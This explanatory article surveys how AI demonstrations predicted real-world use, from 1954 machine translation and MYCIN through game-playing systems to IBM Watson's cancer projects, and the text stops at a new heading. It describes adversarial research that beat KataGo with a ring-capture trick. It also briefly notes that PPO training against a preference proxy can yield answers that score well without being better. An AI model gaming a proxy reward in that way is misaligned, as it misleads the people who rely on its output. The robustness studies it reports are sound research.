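# How well AI benchmark and demonstration victories have predicted success in deployment

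## What a demonstration shows and what deployment requires

Since the 1950s, people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have often introduced them to the public with a victory, such as beating a chess champion, winning a quiz show or a desert race, or outperforming doctors on a test. Newspapers, investors and the builders themselves then expected the system or its successors to do useful work soon. Some did, but in other cases the useful work came decades late and from a different technology, or never came at all. Judging how well such victories have predicted useful work requires a few terms that people often confuse when they talk about AI.

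A *demonstration* is a public showing, often a contest, that a system can do a task at least once under stated conditions. The chess computer Deep Blue gave one when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. ImageNet, for example, is a collection of photographs that programs sort into 1,000 classes. *Deployment* is the regular use of a system by its intended users in their own working conditions, as when an office runs a translation program on whatever documents arrive that day.

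*Predictive validity* is how well a test score forecasts a later result that people care about. A driving test has predictive validity if people who do well on it later have fewer crashes. *Construct validity* is whether a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Chess is the usual cautionary example, because people once took it for a test of general intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that researchers who learned to build chess programs ended up with programs and knowledge that carried over only to similar board games.

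*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it meets in use. Even a slight shift can hurt performance. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reports that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet by following the original procedure, well-known programs did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, though their ranking stayed the same. A *proxy measure* is an easily scored substitute for the result that matters, such as words translated per minute in place of the hours a translation saves its readers.

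A claim that an AI system "worked in deployment" can mean that it gave correct results on real inputs, that it improved the outcome people wanted, or that many people adopted it. A system can easily succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. A program can recommend the right drug and leave patients no better off, because their doctors would have chosen the same drug anyway. An organisation can adopt a program that makes its work slower. A program that would help can go unused because logging on takes too long.

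### One success and steady success

Suppose a job has 20 steps, all of which have to go right, and a system gets each step right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it finishes the job about 12% of the time (0.9^20). To finish nine jobs in ten, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time, with roughly a twentieth as many errors. Someone watching a single step would probably not notice the difference between a 90% success rate and a 99.5% one.

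Repeated attempts can make a system look more capable in a demonstration than it is in deployment. A system that succeeds on 5% of independent tries will succeed at least once in 100 tries with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. A team that can make 100 attempts and show the best one will almost certainly have a success to show, while a customer who gets one try per job will see the system fail 19 times out of 20. *Reliability* is how often a system succeeds over many ordinary attempts. Some jobs need only one success. Someone trying to break into a computer network can tolerate 95 failures in 100 tries if nobody notices them, but someone prescribing antibiotics can't tolerate that failure rate.

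Both calculations are simplifications. Real failures cluster, since a program may fail on the same awkward document every time, and then a hundred retries help much less than the formula predicts. In the 20-step job, the success rate will be well above 12% if the system or a person supervising it catches bad steps and redoes them. Still, the calculations give the right idea of how large the gap between a good demonstration and a dependable tool can be.

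### Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed them in English. IBM and Georgetown University had built the system. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs how it worked. The dictionary held 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately, and six rules chose between translations and put words in order. The stem "ugl-", for instance, had two English equivalents, "coal" and "angle", and a code that made the program check the next item. The program printed "angle" if that item was the ending "-a" and "coal" if it was "-ya".

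*Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), a front-page story in The New York Times, reported "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, reportedly forecast that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three, years".

The 1954 Georgetown system translated more than 60 sentences that the team had chosen in advance. None was a question, a negative or a compound sentence. No dictionary item had more than two English equivalents, and the rules used only neighbouring items as context. Most of the sentences were about organic chemistry, and Hutchins thinks the rules for these had some generality. The journalists preferred the 20 or so sentences on other topics, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", for which the team had written special dictionary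 entries and codes. When Georgetown got money for a full-scale project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it.

By the mid-1960s the US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work, and the agencies funding it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee to evaluate the results. ALPAC (1966) found no useful machine translation of general scientific text and no prospect of any soon. When Georgetown tried to produce usable translations in 1962, human editors had to correct the output, and the process took longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In a reading test on physics documents, people given raw machine output were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than people given a human translation.

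The US Air Force was nevertheless running a machine translation service, with human editors, at its Foreign Technology Division, although it was no improvement on human translation. The service cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while another government office used part-time specialist translators, who charged $16 per 1,000 English words for work that experts judged to be better. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had organised the field's first conference in 1952, had already shown in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) how machine translation could fail to help. He imagined a page that a hundred scientists want to read. A machine saves the translator two hours, but if its clumsy English takes each scientist twelve minutes to read instead of six, the readers lose ten hours between them, so the machine's speed is a misleading proxy for its usefulness in this case.

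ALPAC also printed some of the 1954 sentences beside recent output from four working systems and noted that the old ones were more readable. The committee wrote that early results on simple or selected text had been "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the 1954 system was a showcase built to attract attention and funds, so ALPAC should not have compared it with systems that had to handle whole articles. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the report's stronger evidence, which was the reading tests and the costs. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years.

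### MYCIN

The translation demonstration was a weak test, so it is no great surprise that little followed from it directly. MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, had a much better test. It questioned a doctor about a patient with a serious infection and recommended antibiotics. Its builders had drawn its rules from specialists' judgement, published cases and hospital records.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a trial in which a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, shuffled the prescriptions and sent them to eight outside experts, who did not know that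 one of the prescribers was a computer. The experts found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student.

The result supports the claim that MYCIN was at least as good as the specialists, but not much more, because the study covered only ten cases and MYCIN led the best specialist by 52 favourable ratings to 50, out of 80. The study measured experts' opinions of prescriptions, and no patient's recovery depended on it. A less quoted finding, which bears on how much patients stood to gain, is that a majority of the experts accepted MYCIN's choice in seven of the ten cases and the treatment the patients had actually received in seven as well. MYCIN's advantage over the hospital's doctors was mostly that it prescribed fewer drugs. The doctors had prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those,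 one drug or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patients, or what it would cost.

MYCIN's builders stopped developing it in late 1978, before the study appeared, and never ran the trial on hospital wards that they had intended from the start, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives their reasons. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results that were already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour or an hour. Most physicians were content with how they chose antibiotics and felt no need for help. Two of the project's infection specialists were leaving, and money for extending the program's medical knowledge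 was hard to find. Over the next five years, new drugs came into use and MYCIN's knowledge went out of date.

None of these problems concerned the quality of MYCIN's advice, so a test of that advice on written summaries could not have detected them. MYCIN's builders therefore designed their next program, ONCOCIN, around the routine of a cancer clinic. ONCOCIN replaced a form that doctors had been filling in by hand, and using it took them five to seven minutes. The Stanford clinic used it on a limited scale from May 1981.

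### The first-step objection

Bar-Hillel had a more general complaint about early successes, which he illustrated with machine translation. The many problems that researchers had solved quickly were "just the simplest ones", Bar-Hillel (1959) wrote in *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States*, and the few that remained were very hard, though researchers felt that a working system was close. His best-known example is the sentence "The box is in the pen". To see that "pen" here means an enclosure for children, Macklovitch (1995) explains, a reader has to know the rough sizes of boxes, playpens and writing pens, and reason that a thing is normally smaller than its container. No translation program of the time could do anything like this. Bar-Hillel also saw a danger in output that was smooth and 95% correct, because an editor would have few clues to where the errors were.

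The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus extended the argument to the whole field. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found that game playing, problem solving and translation had all shown "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". He later wrote of a "first-step fallacy", the assumption that any early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) traces the term to Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Decades later, people still used the language of steps to describe Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-show system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

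Some first steps did lead to later success, which counts against the objection. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. A few years later a program called MacHack beat him, as a reviewer in the New York Review of Books noted. In 1962 Bar-Hillel called the complete automation of translation "wholly utopian", but the linguist Victor Yngve told ALPAC that it would one day be feasible and economical, though nobody could say when. Yngve was right. Prószéky writes in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report* that machine translation changed markedly in the 1990s, once researchers had large collections of text to work with. Today's language models "can speak hundreds of languages", Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*.

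That success came from systems that learn from examples, not from adding more rules to the 1954 program. Bar-Hillel had mentioned the idea in 1962 but dismissed it as premature, which it was at the time. One commentator at the time of the New York demonstration called it a "Kitty Hawk" flight, after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. That comparison has proved more accurate than Dostert's forecast, since success did follow, but after about forty years instead of five. The objection is therefore sound against inferring from one demonstrated ability that another will soon follow, but it gives no reason to think that the goal is out of reach. Treating an early failure as permanent is much the same mistake in reverse, so every result in this history needs a date.

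The cases that follow are chess, Go and video games; Watson; self-driving cars; medical imaging; protein and weather prediction; professional exams; coding benchmarks; and hacking contests. They are the best-known cases in which a celebrated result raised hopes or fears about practical use and there is some record of what happened afterwards. Famous cases are not a representative sample. Many demonstrations impressed nobody and were forgotten, and plenty of useful software, such as spam filters, spread without winning a famous contest. Spectacular disappointments are also easier to remember than ordinary ones, and the newest systems have had little time to succeed or fail. The success rate among these cases is therefore not a reliable estimate of the next demonstration's chances. The cases are more useful for comparing what the winners were tested on with what their users later needed.

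## Chess, Go and video games

Success in a game is easy to judge because the rules determine who won, whereas evaluating MYCIN took eight experts. Four programs became famous between 1997 and 2019 by beating top human players. None of them was regularly used outside its game, but some of their methods were, and one helped to produce ChatGPT.

### Deep Blue, 1997

IBM's Deep Blue chose its chess moves by searching through sequences of moves and replies, scoring the positions it reached, and picking the move that led to the best result it could force. Special-purpose chips let it score 200 million positions a second. Most of its knowledge of chess came from people. In IEEE Spectrum, Murray Campbell, one of its builders, attributed part of its improvement to detecting more patterns in a position and giving them values.

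Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov by 4–2 in February 1996. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the team prepared for the rematch by improving the scoring function and endgame databases and bringing in more grandmasters as advisers. In May 1997, the machine won by 3½–2½ under standard tournament time limits. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could possibly have drawn, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. He accused IBM of cheating and demanded another match, but IBM declined and retired the machine. Over the two matches, Deep Blue won three games, lost four and drew five, which is too few games to show how often it would have beaten him.

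IBM credits Deep Blue with a wide influence on financial modelling, data mining and drug development. It gives no measured results for any of these, and it describes the use of many processors in parallel rather than the reuse of the chess program. IBM's next public contestant, Watson, was a different system. The clearest benefit was to chess players, who got better training software. Deep Blue made little use of machine learning, in which a program improves through examples or practice, yet Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, attributed most of AI's progress since 1997 to it in IoT World Today's *25 Years Ago Today*.

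### AlphaGo, 2016

Go is much harder to search than chess. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means checking some 3.9 billion sequences instead of 1.5 million. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, reduced the search by learning which moves were worth considering. Hassabis (2026) explains the steps in *From games to biology and beyond*. Neural networks, which are programs that adjust millions of internal numbers to fit examples, first learned plausible moves from the games of human experts. AlphaGo then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the choices that had led to wins. During a match, it searched only the most promising sequences.

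In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in Seoul in a match without handicaps. Lee won the fourth game. Fortune (2016) reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, told reporters the loss would help his team find weaknesses in the program. In 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0, and DeepMind retired it from competition.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II, 2019

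Video games added hidden information and long chains of decisions. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each team sees only the part of the map near its own units and buildings. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, chose about 20,000 actions in a game of about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a ten-month training run. Five copies of one neural network, each controlling one character or "hero", played 80% of their practice games against the latest version of themselves and 20% against older versions. They earned rewards for winning and smaller rewards for intermediate steps such as collecting resources.

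OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019 in a restricted version of the game. The program could play 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed several items that let a player control more than one unit at a time. Hand-written scripts bought its equipment. It also received the state of the game as numbers, all at once, whereas a human has to click around the map to see it.

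A few days later OpenAI opened the program to the public, which was a better test of reliability than the match. Over four days 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against it, and it won 99.4% of them. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but without those its win rate was still 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it. OpenAI ended the training run on 22 April. It then trained a new version from scratch to check its methods, and stopped once that version was beating the old one in more than 98% of games.

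DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which players build an economy and an army. In matches revealed in January 2019, it beat two professionals 5–0 each. They played on one map with one of the game's three races, and AlphaStar could see every visible part of the map without moving a camera. One of the professionals then beat a version that had to move the camera. By October 2019, a version with a camera and a limit on its rate of actions played all three races and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. Berner and colleagues note that its training differed from OpenAI Five's. DeepMind used human replays and a league of programs, some of which trained to beat certain others. Like OpenAI Five, AlphaStar has no known use outside its game.

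### Why games suit machines

All four programs worked under conditions that few jobs offer. The rules are exact, so a computer can work out which moves are legal and what each one does. The score is clear. Practice is unlimited because a lost game uses only computing time, whereas a trainee surgeon's mistakes can harm patients. The simulator is perfect because the program practices on the same game it will play later, so the only distribution shift comes from the opponent.

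Berner and colleagues suggested that their methods could solve any continuous zero-sum contest between two teams, provided that computers can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once. Many games meet these conditions, but very little paid work does. In the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, also contrasted games with the real world, where "no-one gives us a rulebook".

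### From AlphaGo to YouTube

People who say that AlphaGo "led to" something useful may mean that the *system* transferred, which happens when people give the same trained program another job, or that the *method* did, which happens when they use the training procedure to build a different program for another job. AlphaGo as a system could only play Go, but its method transferred widely.

DeepMind made its game-playing systems more general by removing knowledge that people had supplied. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. AlphaZero started with only the rules of each game and learned chess in 9 hours, shogi in 12 hours and Go in 13 days, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero*. MuZero wasn't given the rules either. It learned from experience to predict how good a position is, which action is best and how good the last action was, and it used those predictions to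 plan. A method that doesn't need to be given the rules can in principle work on problems whose rules nobody has written down.

The first such problem was video compression. YouTube widely uses the VP9 format, whose encoder picks a number from 0 to 255 for every frame to set how heavily to compress it. The whole video has to fit within a size limit, so data used on a conversation at the start of a clip is not available for a football match at the end. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, turned this into a game in which MuZero competed against its own past results. After encoding a video, the program scored a win if it had done better than its running average on that video and a loss if it had done worse. Staying within the size limit came first, and picture quality counted only when both the new attempt and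 the average were within it.

On 3,062 five-second test clips, the new encoder needed on average 6.28% less data for the same measured quality. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reported an average saving of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic. The saving in deployment was about a third smaller than on the benchmark, though the comparison is loose because the videos were different. The benchmark also measured quality with a formula that compares pixels, which is only a proxy for viewers' opinions. Even so, the benchmark result predicted a real but modest gain. It helped that compression already resembles a game, because the encoder serves as the simulator and file size is easy to measure.

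### Algorithms and mathematics

Later versions of AlphaZero follow the same pattern. Google DeepMind credits them with faster algorithms for sorting, hashing (a way of looking up stored data) and multiplying matrices, and says these algorithms are used trillions of times a day. The task suits the method because a computer can check whether a sorting program sorts correctly and time how long it takes.

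Mathematics became suitable for AlphaZero's methods once programs could write proofs in a formal language, because software can then check every step. AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, combines language models with AlphaZero's learning and search. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. An advanced version of Google's Gemini model reached gold-medal standard in 2025, using an approach that Hassabis describes only as inspired by AlphaGo.

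AlphaEvolve is less closely related to AlphaGo. In this system, a Gemini language model proposes changes to computer code, automatic tests score the results, and the model then builds on the better versions. Hassabis likens it to AlphaGo's search but doesn't claim that it contains AlphaZero. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google was using the system regularly to design its AI chips, and that it had reduced by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes for each item stored. Mathematicians including Terence Tao had also used it in solving problems posed by Paul Erdős.

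Hassabis also treats the Seoul match as the moment he knew the technology was ready for science, including AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. As the company's head, he has an interest in presenting such links as strong. AlphaFold learned from known protein structures rather than by playing against itself, so in that case DeepMind gained confidence from the match more than a method.

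### From Dota to ChatGPT

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm its researchers had published in 2017 after trying it on simulated robots and Atari games. The Dota team considered other algorithms, but PPO was the first to make any progress. The project then showed that PPO could work at very large scale.

PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and those that turned out worse less likely, while discouraging large changes at any one update. For each action, let *r* be its probability under the new version of the program divided by its probability under the old one, and let *A* be the advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO adjusts the program to maximise the average of

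min(*rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*),

where "clip" holds *r* within the stated range and ε is a small number, often 0.2. Suppose a good action had a probability of 10%. Raising it to 12% improves the total, but raising it further in the same update gains nothing. The limit matters because a program that changes too much after a few lucky games can lose what it had already learned.

The formula is not specific to games. In 2022 OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT, a language model meant to follow instructions. People ranked several answers to the same request, a second network learned to predict their rankings, and PPO adjusted the language model to produce answers the second network scored highly. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its original style. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which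 had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released that November, in much the same way.

ChatGPT used OpenAI Five's training method but none of its 159 million parameters. The method transferred imperfectly because Dota has a true score, whereas the network that predicts people's rankings of answers is only a proxy for what they want. With enough training against that proxy, a model can learn to write answers that score well without being any better. The method's use in ChatGPT was OpenAI Five's main practical legacy, but it could not have been predicted from the market for Dota-playing software or from the victory over OG, which provided no evidence about language.

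### KataGo and the circular group

A program can also have a weakness that thousands of ordinary games never expose. KataGo is a free Go program, built on AlphaZero's method, that many enthusiasts and professionals use to practise and to analyse their games. By the usual measures it is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose to attack KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

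Researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones, and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to help predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used. That was close to a technicality, and it worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. The researchers blocked it and trained another attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million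 positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stayed above 99% until a move before it lost the ring.

The attacker plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but a person can use its trick without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which is an enormous advantage.

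Ordinary strong play is much less effective against KataGo than exploiting its weakness. An expert who knew the weakness could win even after giving KataGo a handicap, but Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a handicap himself when he beat a newer version 2–1 in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin received two stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours a game while KataGo had 20 seconds a move.

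KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by having the program start a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the second defence, attacker and defender took turns training for nine rounds. In the third, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the win rate of the attacker trained against each version.

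| KataGo version or defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
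| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences stopped the attacks they were trained against, and new attacks usually needed more computation or won less often. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. No defence stopped every new attacker, however, and most of the successful attacks were variants of the same ring. Wu had suspected that the patch-by-patch network was to blame, but the transformer result makes that unlikely. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never see the positions it misjudges. *ResTNet* (2024) combined the patch-by-patch and transformer designs and reduced the attack's average success rate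 from about 70%, but not to zero.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all of them. The KataGo project announced that its training run switched to transformers in August 2026. The transformer networks play better, but the earlier experiment gives no reason to expect that the change alone will remove the weakness.

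Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The weakness hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to review a game, because rings of stones are rare in normal play, but it would matter a great deal if somebody stood to gain from making the program lose. A 99% win rate against ordinary opponents is good evidence that the program will beat the next one, but little evidence that it will beat someone who has studied it to find its weaknesses.

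## IBM Watson, from Jeopardy! to cancer treatment

After chess, IBM chose its next challenge with customers in mind. *Jeopardy!* is an American quiz show in which three contestants race to answer clues on almost any subject and lose money when they are wrong. To win, a program would have to find precise answers in ordinary English text, which companies hold in huge quantities. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) listed health care among the fields where such a program could help professionals make decisions. Watson is therefore a fairer test than Deep Blue of whether winning a demonstration predicts useful work.

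### How Watson answered a clue

Watson ran on software called DeepQA, which worked in stages. Given the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", DeepQA first parsed it to determine that the answer was a man. It then searched a stored library of encyclopedias, news reports and other texts, without an internet connection, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues, and later stages could not recover it if the search had missed it.

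A quick filter cut the list of candidate answers to roughly 100. For each remaining candidate, DeepQA searched again for passages that mentioned it along with words from the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rated how well the evidence supported it. For a clue about someone who received a pardon, one passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A scorer that counted shared words rated Ford and Nixon about equally, but one that compared grammatical structure rated Nixon higher because he was the one pardoned. Other scorers checked facts such as dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, they ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes.

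Finally, a program trained on old clues with known answers combined the scores into a confidence, an estimate of the chance that the answer was right. Watson normally buzzed only if its confidence in its best answer was above a threshold, taking the state of the game into account. The process took two hours per clue on a single processor, so IBM spread it over 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to between three and five seconds.

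By 2010, Watson answered about 70% of the clues held out of its training and got about 85% of those right. IBM's previous question-answering system, after a month of adaptation, had scored 13% on a sample of 500 clues. On 14 January 2011, Watson beat two of the show's greatest champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown, New York. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recounts the match, which aired a month later.

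The match alone was weak evidence of skill. Large bets on a few clues can decide a game, and Ferrucci and colleagues cautioned beforehand that a small number of games would not be statistically meaningful. The tests on thousands of unseen clues were much stronger evidence and leave little doubt that Watson was very good at *Jeopardy!*

### What a quiz supplies and a clinic does not

The day after the victory, IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. Ferrucci had warned colleagues to be careful what they promised, according to Lohr (2021), whose New York Times article *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* drew on interviews with more than a dozen current and former IBM managers and scientists. Ferrucci explained that his team had built Watson to recognise word patterns and predict answers in a trivia game, and that it might well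 fail a second-grade reading test.

*Jeopardy!* was easier than clinical work in several ways. A clue usually has one short, factual answer that somebody has already written down. A cancer patient may have several defensible treatment options, and the choice can depend on the patient's age, other illnesses, insurance coverage and preferences.

Jeopardy! also came with a large archive of clues and their correct answers. IBM's researchers ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, and they could check each change to the program against those answers. Medicine has no equivalent archive, because hospital records show which treatment a patient received and what happened next, but not what would have happened with a different treatment.

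Watson could also skip Jeopardy! clues when its confidence was low. Answering 70% of clues with 85% precision means getting about 60% of all clues right and 10% wrong, which is good enough to beat champions. A medical program could decline to answer when unsure, which would be safer than guessing, but it would often skip the cases in which a doctor most wanted advice.

Watson received the Jeopardy! clues as clean text, and IBM and the show's producers had agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound, or that needed spoken instructions. Medical records, by contrast, are full of abbreviations, mistakes and gaps.

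IBM had some evidence that DeepQA could do more than play *Jeopardy!*. In 2008, its researchers tried the system on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running research competition. It got about 35% right at first and more than 60% after a few weeks of adaptation, which was better than systems built for that competition. But these questions also had short factual answers, so the experiment showed that the method transferred only to a similar task.

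### The MD Anderson project

Watson's fame attracted customers who wanted their own Watson, but Lohr writes that IBM "had little to sell". Its executives chose health care and started with cancer. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recalled recommending something narrower, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, but said he was told he didn't understand.

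The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM in 2012 on the Oncology Expert Advisor. It was meant to read a patient's records and the medical literature, then suggest treatments and clinical trials. MD Anderson spent $62.1 million on it. Forbes, as quoted in Best Practice AI's *MD Anderson Cancer Center project developing automated cancer treatment recommendation system*, reported that $39.2 million went to IBM and $21.2 million to PricewaterhouseCoopers, which MD Anderson had hired to write a business plan. The project's focus moved from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer. According to Dinsmore's *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, planned pilots at two other hospitals never took place, and IBM ended its support in September 2016.

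The University of Texas released an audit of MD Anderson's Watson project on 31 January 2017, according to Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reported that the auditors found MD Anderson had skirted the university's purchasing rules. The auditors were reviewing purchasing, so their findings are not evidence that Watson gave bad advice.

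Explanations for the project's failure differ. Lohr reports that Watson could not access patient data after MD Anderson switched to a new electronic records system, and that it also struggled with doctors' notes. Lynda Chin, who led the project, said that teaching a machine to read a medical record was much harder than anyone had thought, and that one hospital had too few patients to show which groups respond to which treatments. Dinsmore blames poor management instead, and points out that 18 months into the work the team asked for another $14 million to add five types of leukaemia, an odd request if it already could not get Watson to work with the records. Both accounts are probably partly right. The quiz could not have revealed Watson's difficulty with messy records, whereas loose purchasing and shifting goals can make a project fail with any technology.

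IBM maintained that the project had been a success. A spokesperson told Forbes that the program's recommendations agreed with experts 90% of the time and that MD Anderson could probably have deployed it. The figure comes from the company selling the system, and even if accurate, it doesn't make the project a success. MYCIN also gave good advice, but its builders never got it into use on the wards. A program that can't read a hospital's current records can't help its current patients, however well it did on earlier ones. Without the outside pilots, nobody learned whether the program would work elsewhere.

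### Watson for Oncology

IBM's other early partner was Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which agreed in 2012 to train a product called Watson for Oncology. Hospital staff entered a patient's details, and the program listed treatments in green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended), along with relevant articles.

Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided which facts about a patient mattered and what Watson should recommend in each situation, according to a September 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, republished by Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Watson's search of the literature only supplied background, though buyers could easily assume that it had worked out the recommendations by reading the articles. Watson therefore did not choose treatments using the ability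 that had won *Jeopardy!*, finding an answer by weighing evidence in text.

STAT reporters watched three of the hospital's oncologists and five IBM engineers prepare the program for bladder cancer. Little evidence supported any option for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, but the doctors had to pick colours anyway. One of them, Marisa Kollmeier, called this "the hard part of this whole game".

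A year later, STAT obtained slides that Andrew Norden, IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had presented inside the company in mid-2017. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reports that one or two doctors had trained the program for each type of cancer, using invented patients. The number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. The slides reported "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, a man with lung cancer was already bleeding severely, and the program suggested a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

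The slides did not mention any harm to patients, and Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bleeding case came from system testing. It also defended the use of invented patients, saying that standards of care change too quickly for old records to reflect them. That is reasonable, because a program trained on old records would learn old treatments. But training on invented patients meant that the program learned what a few doctors preferred, with no information about which patients had lived longer. IBM told Fortune (2018) that STAT's account was neither accurate nor timely. It said that the program by then covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals were using IBM's oncology and genomics products.

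### Agreement with doctors

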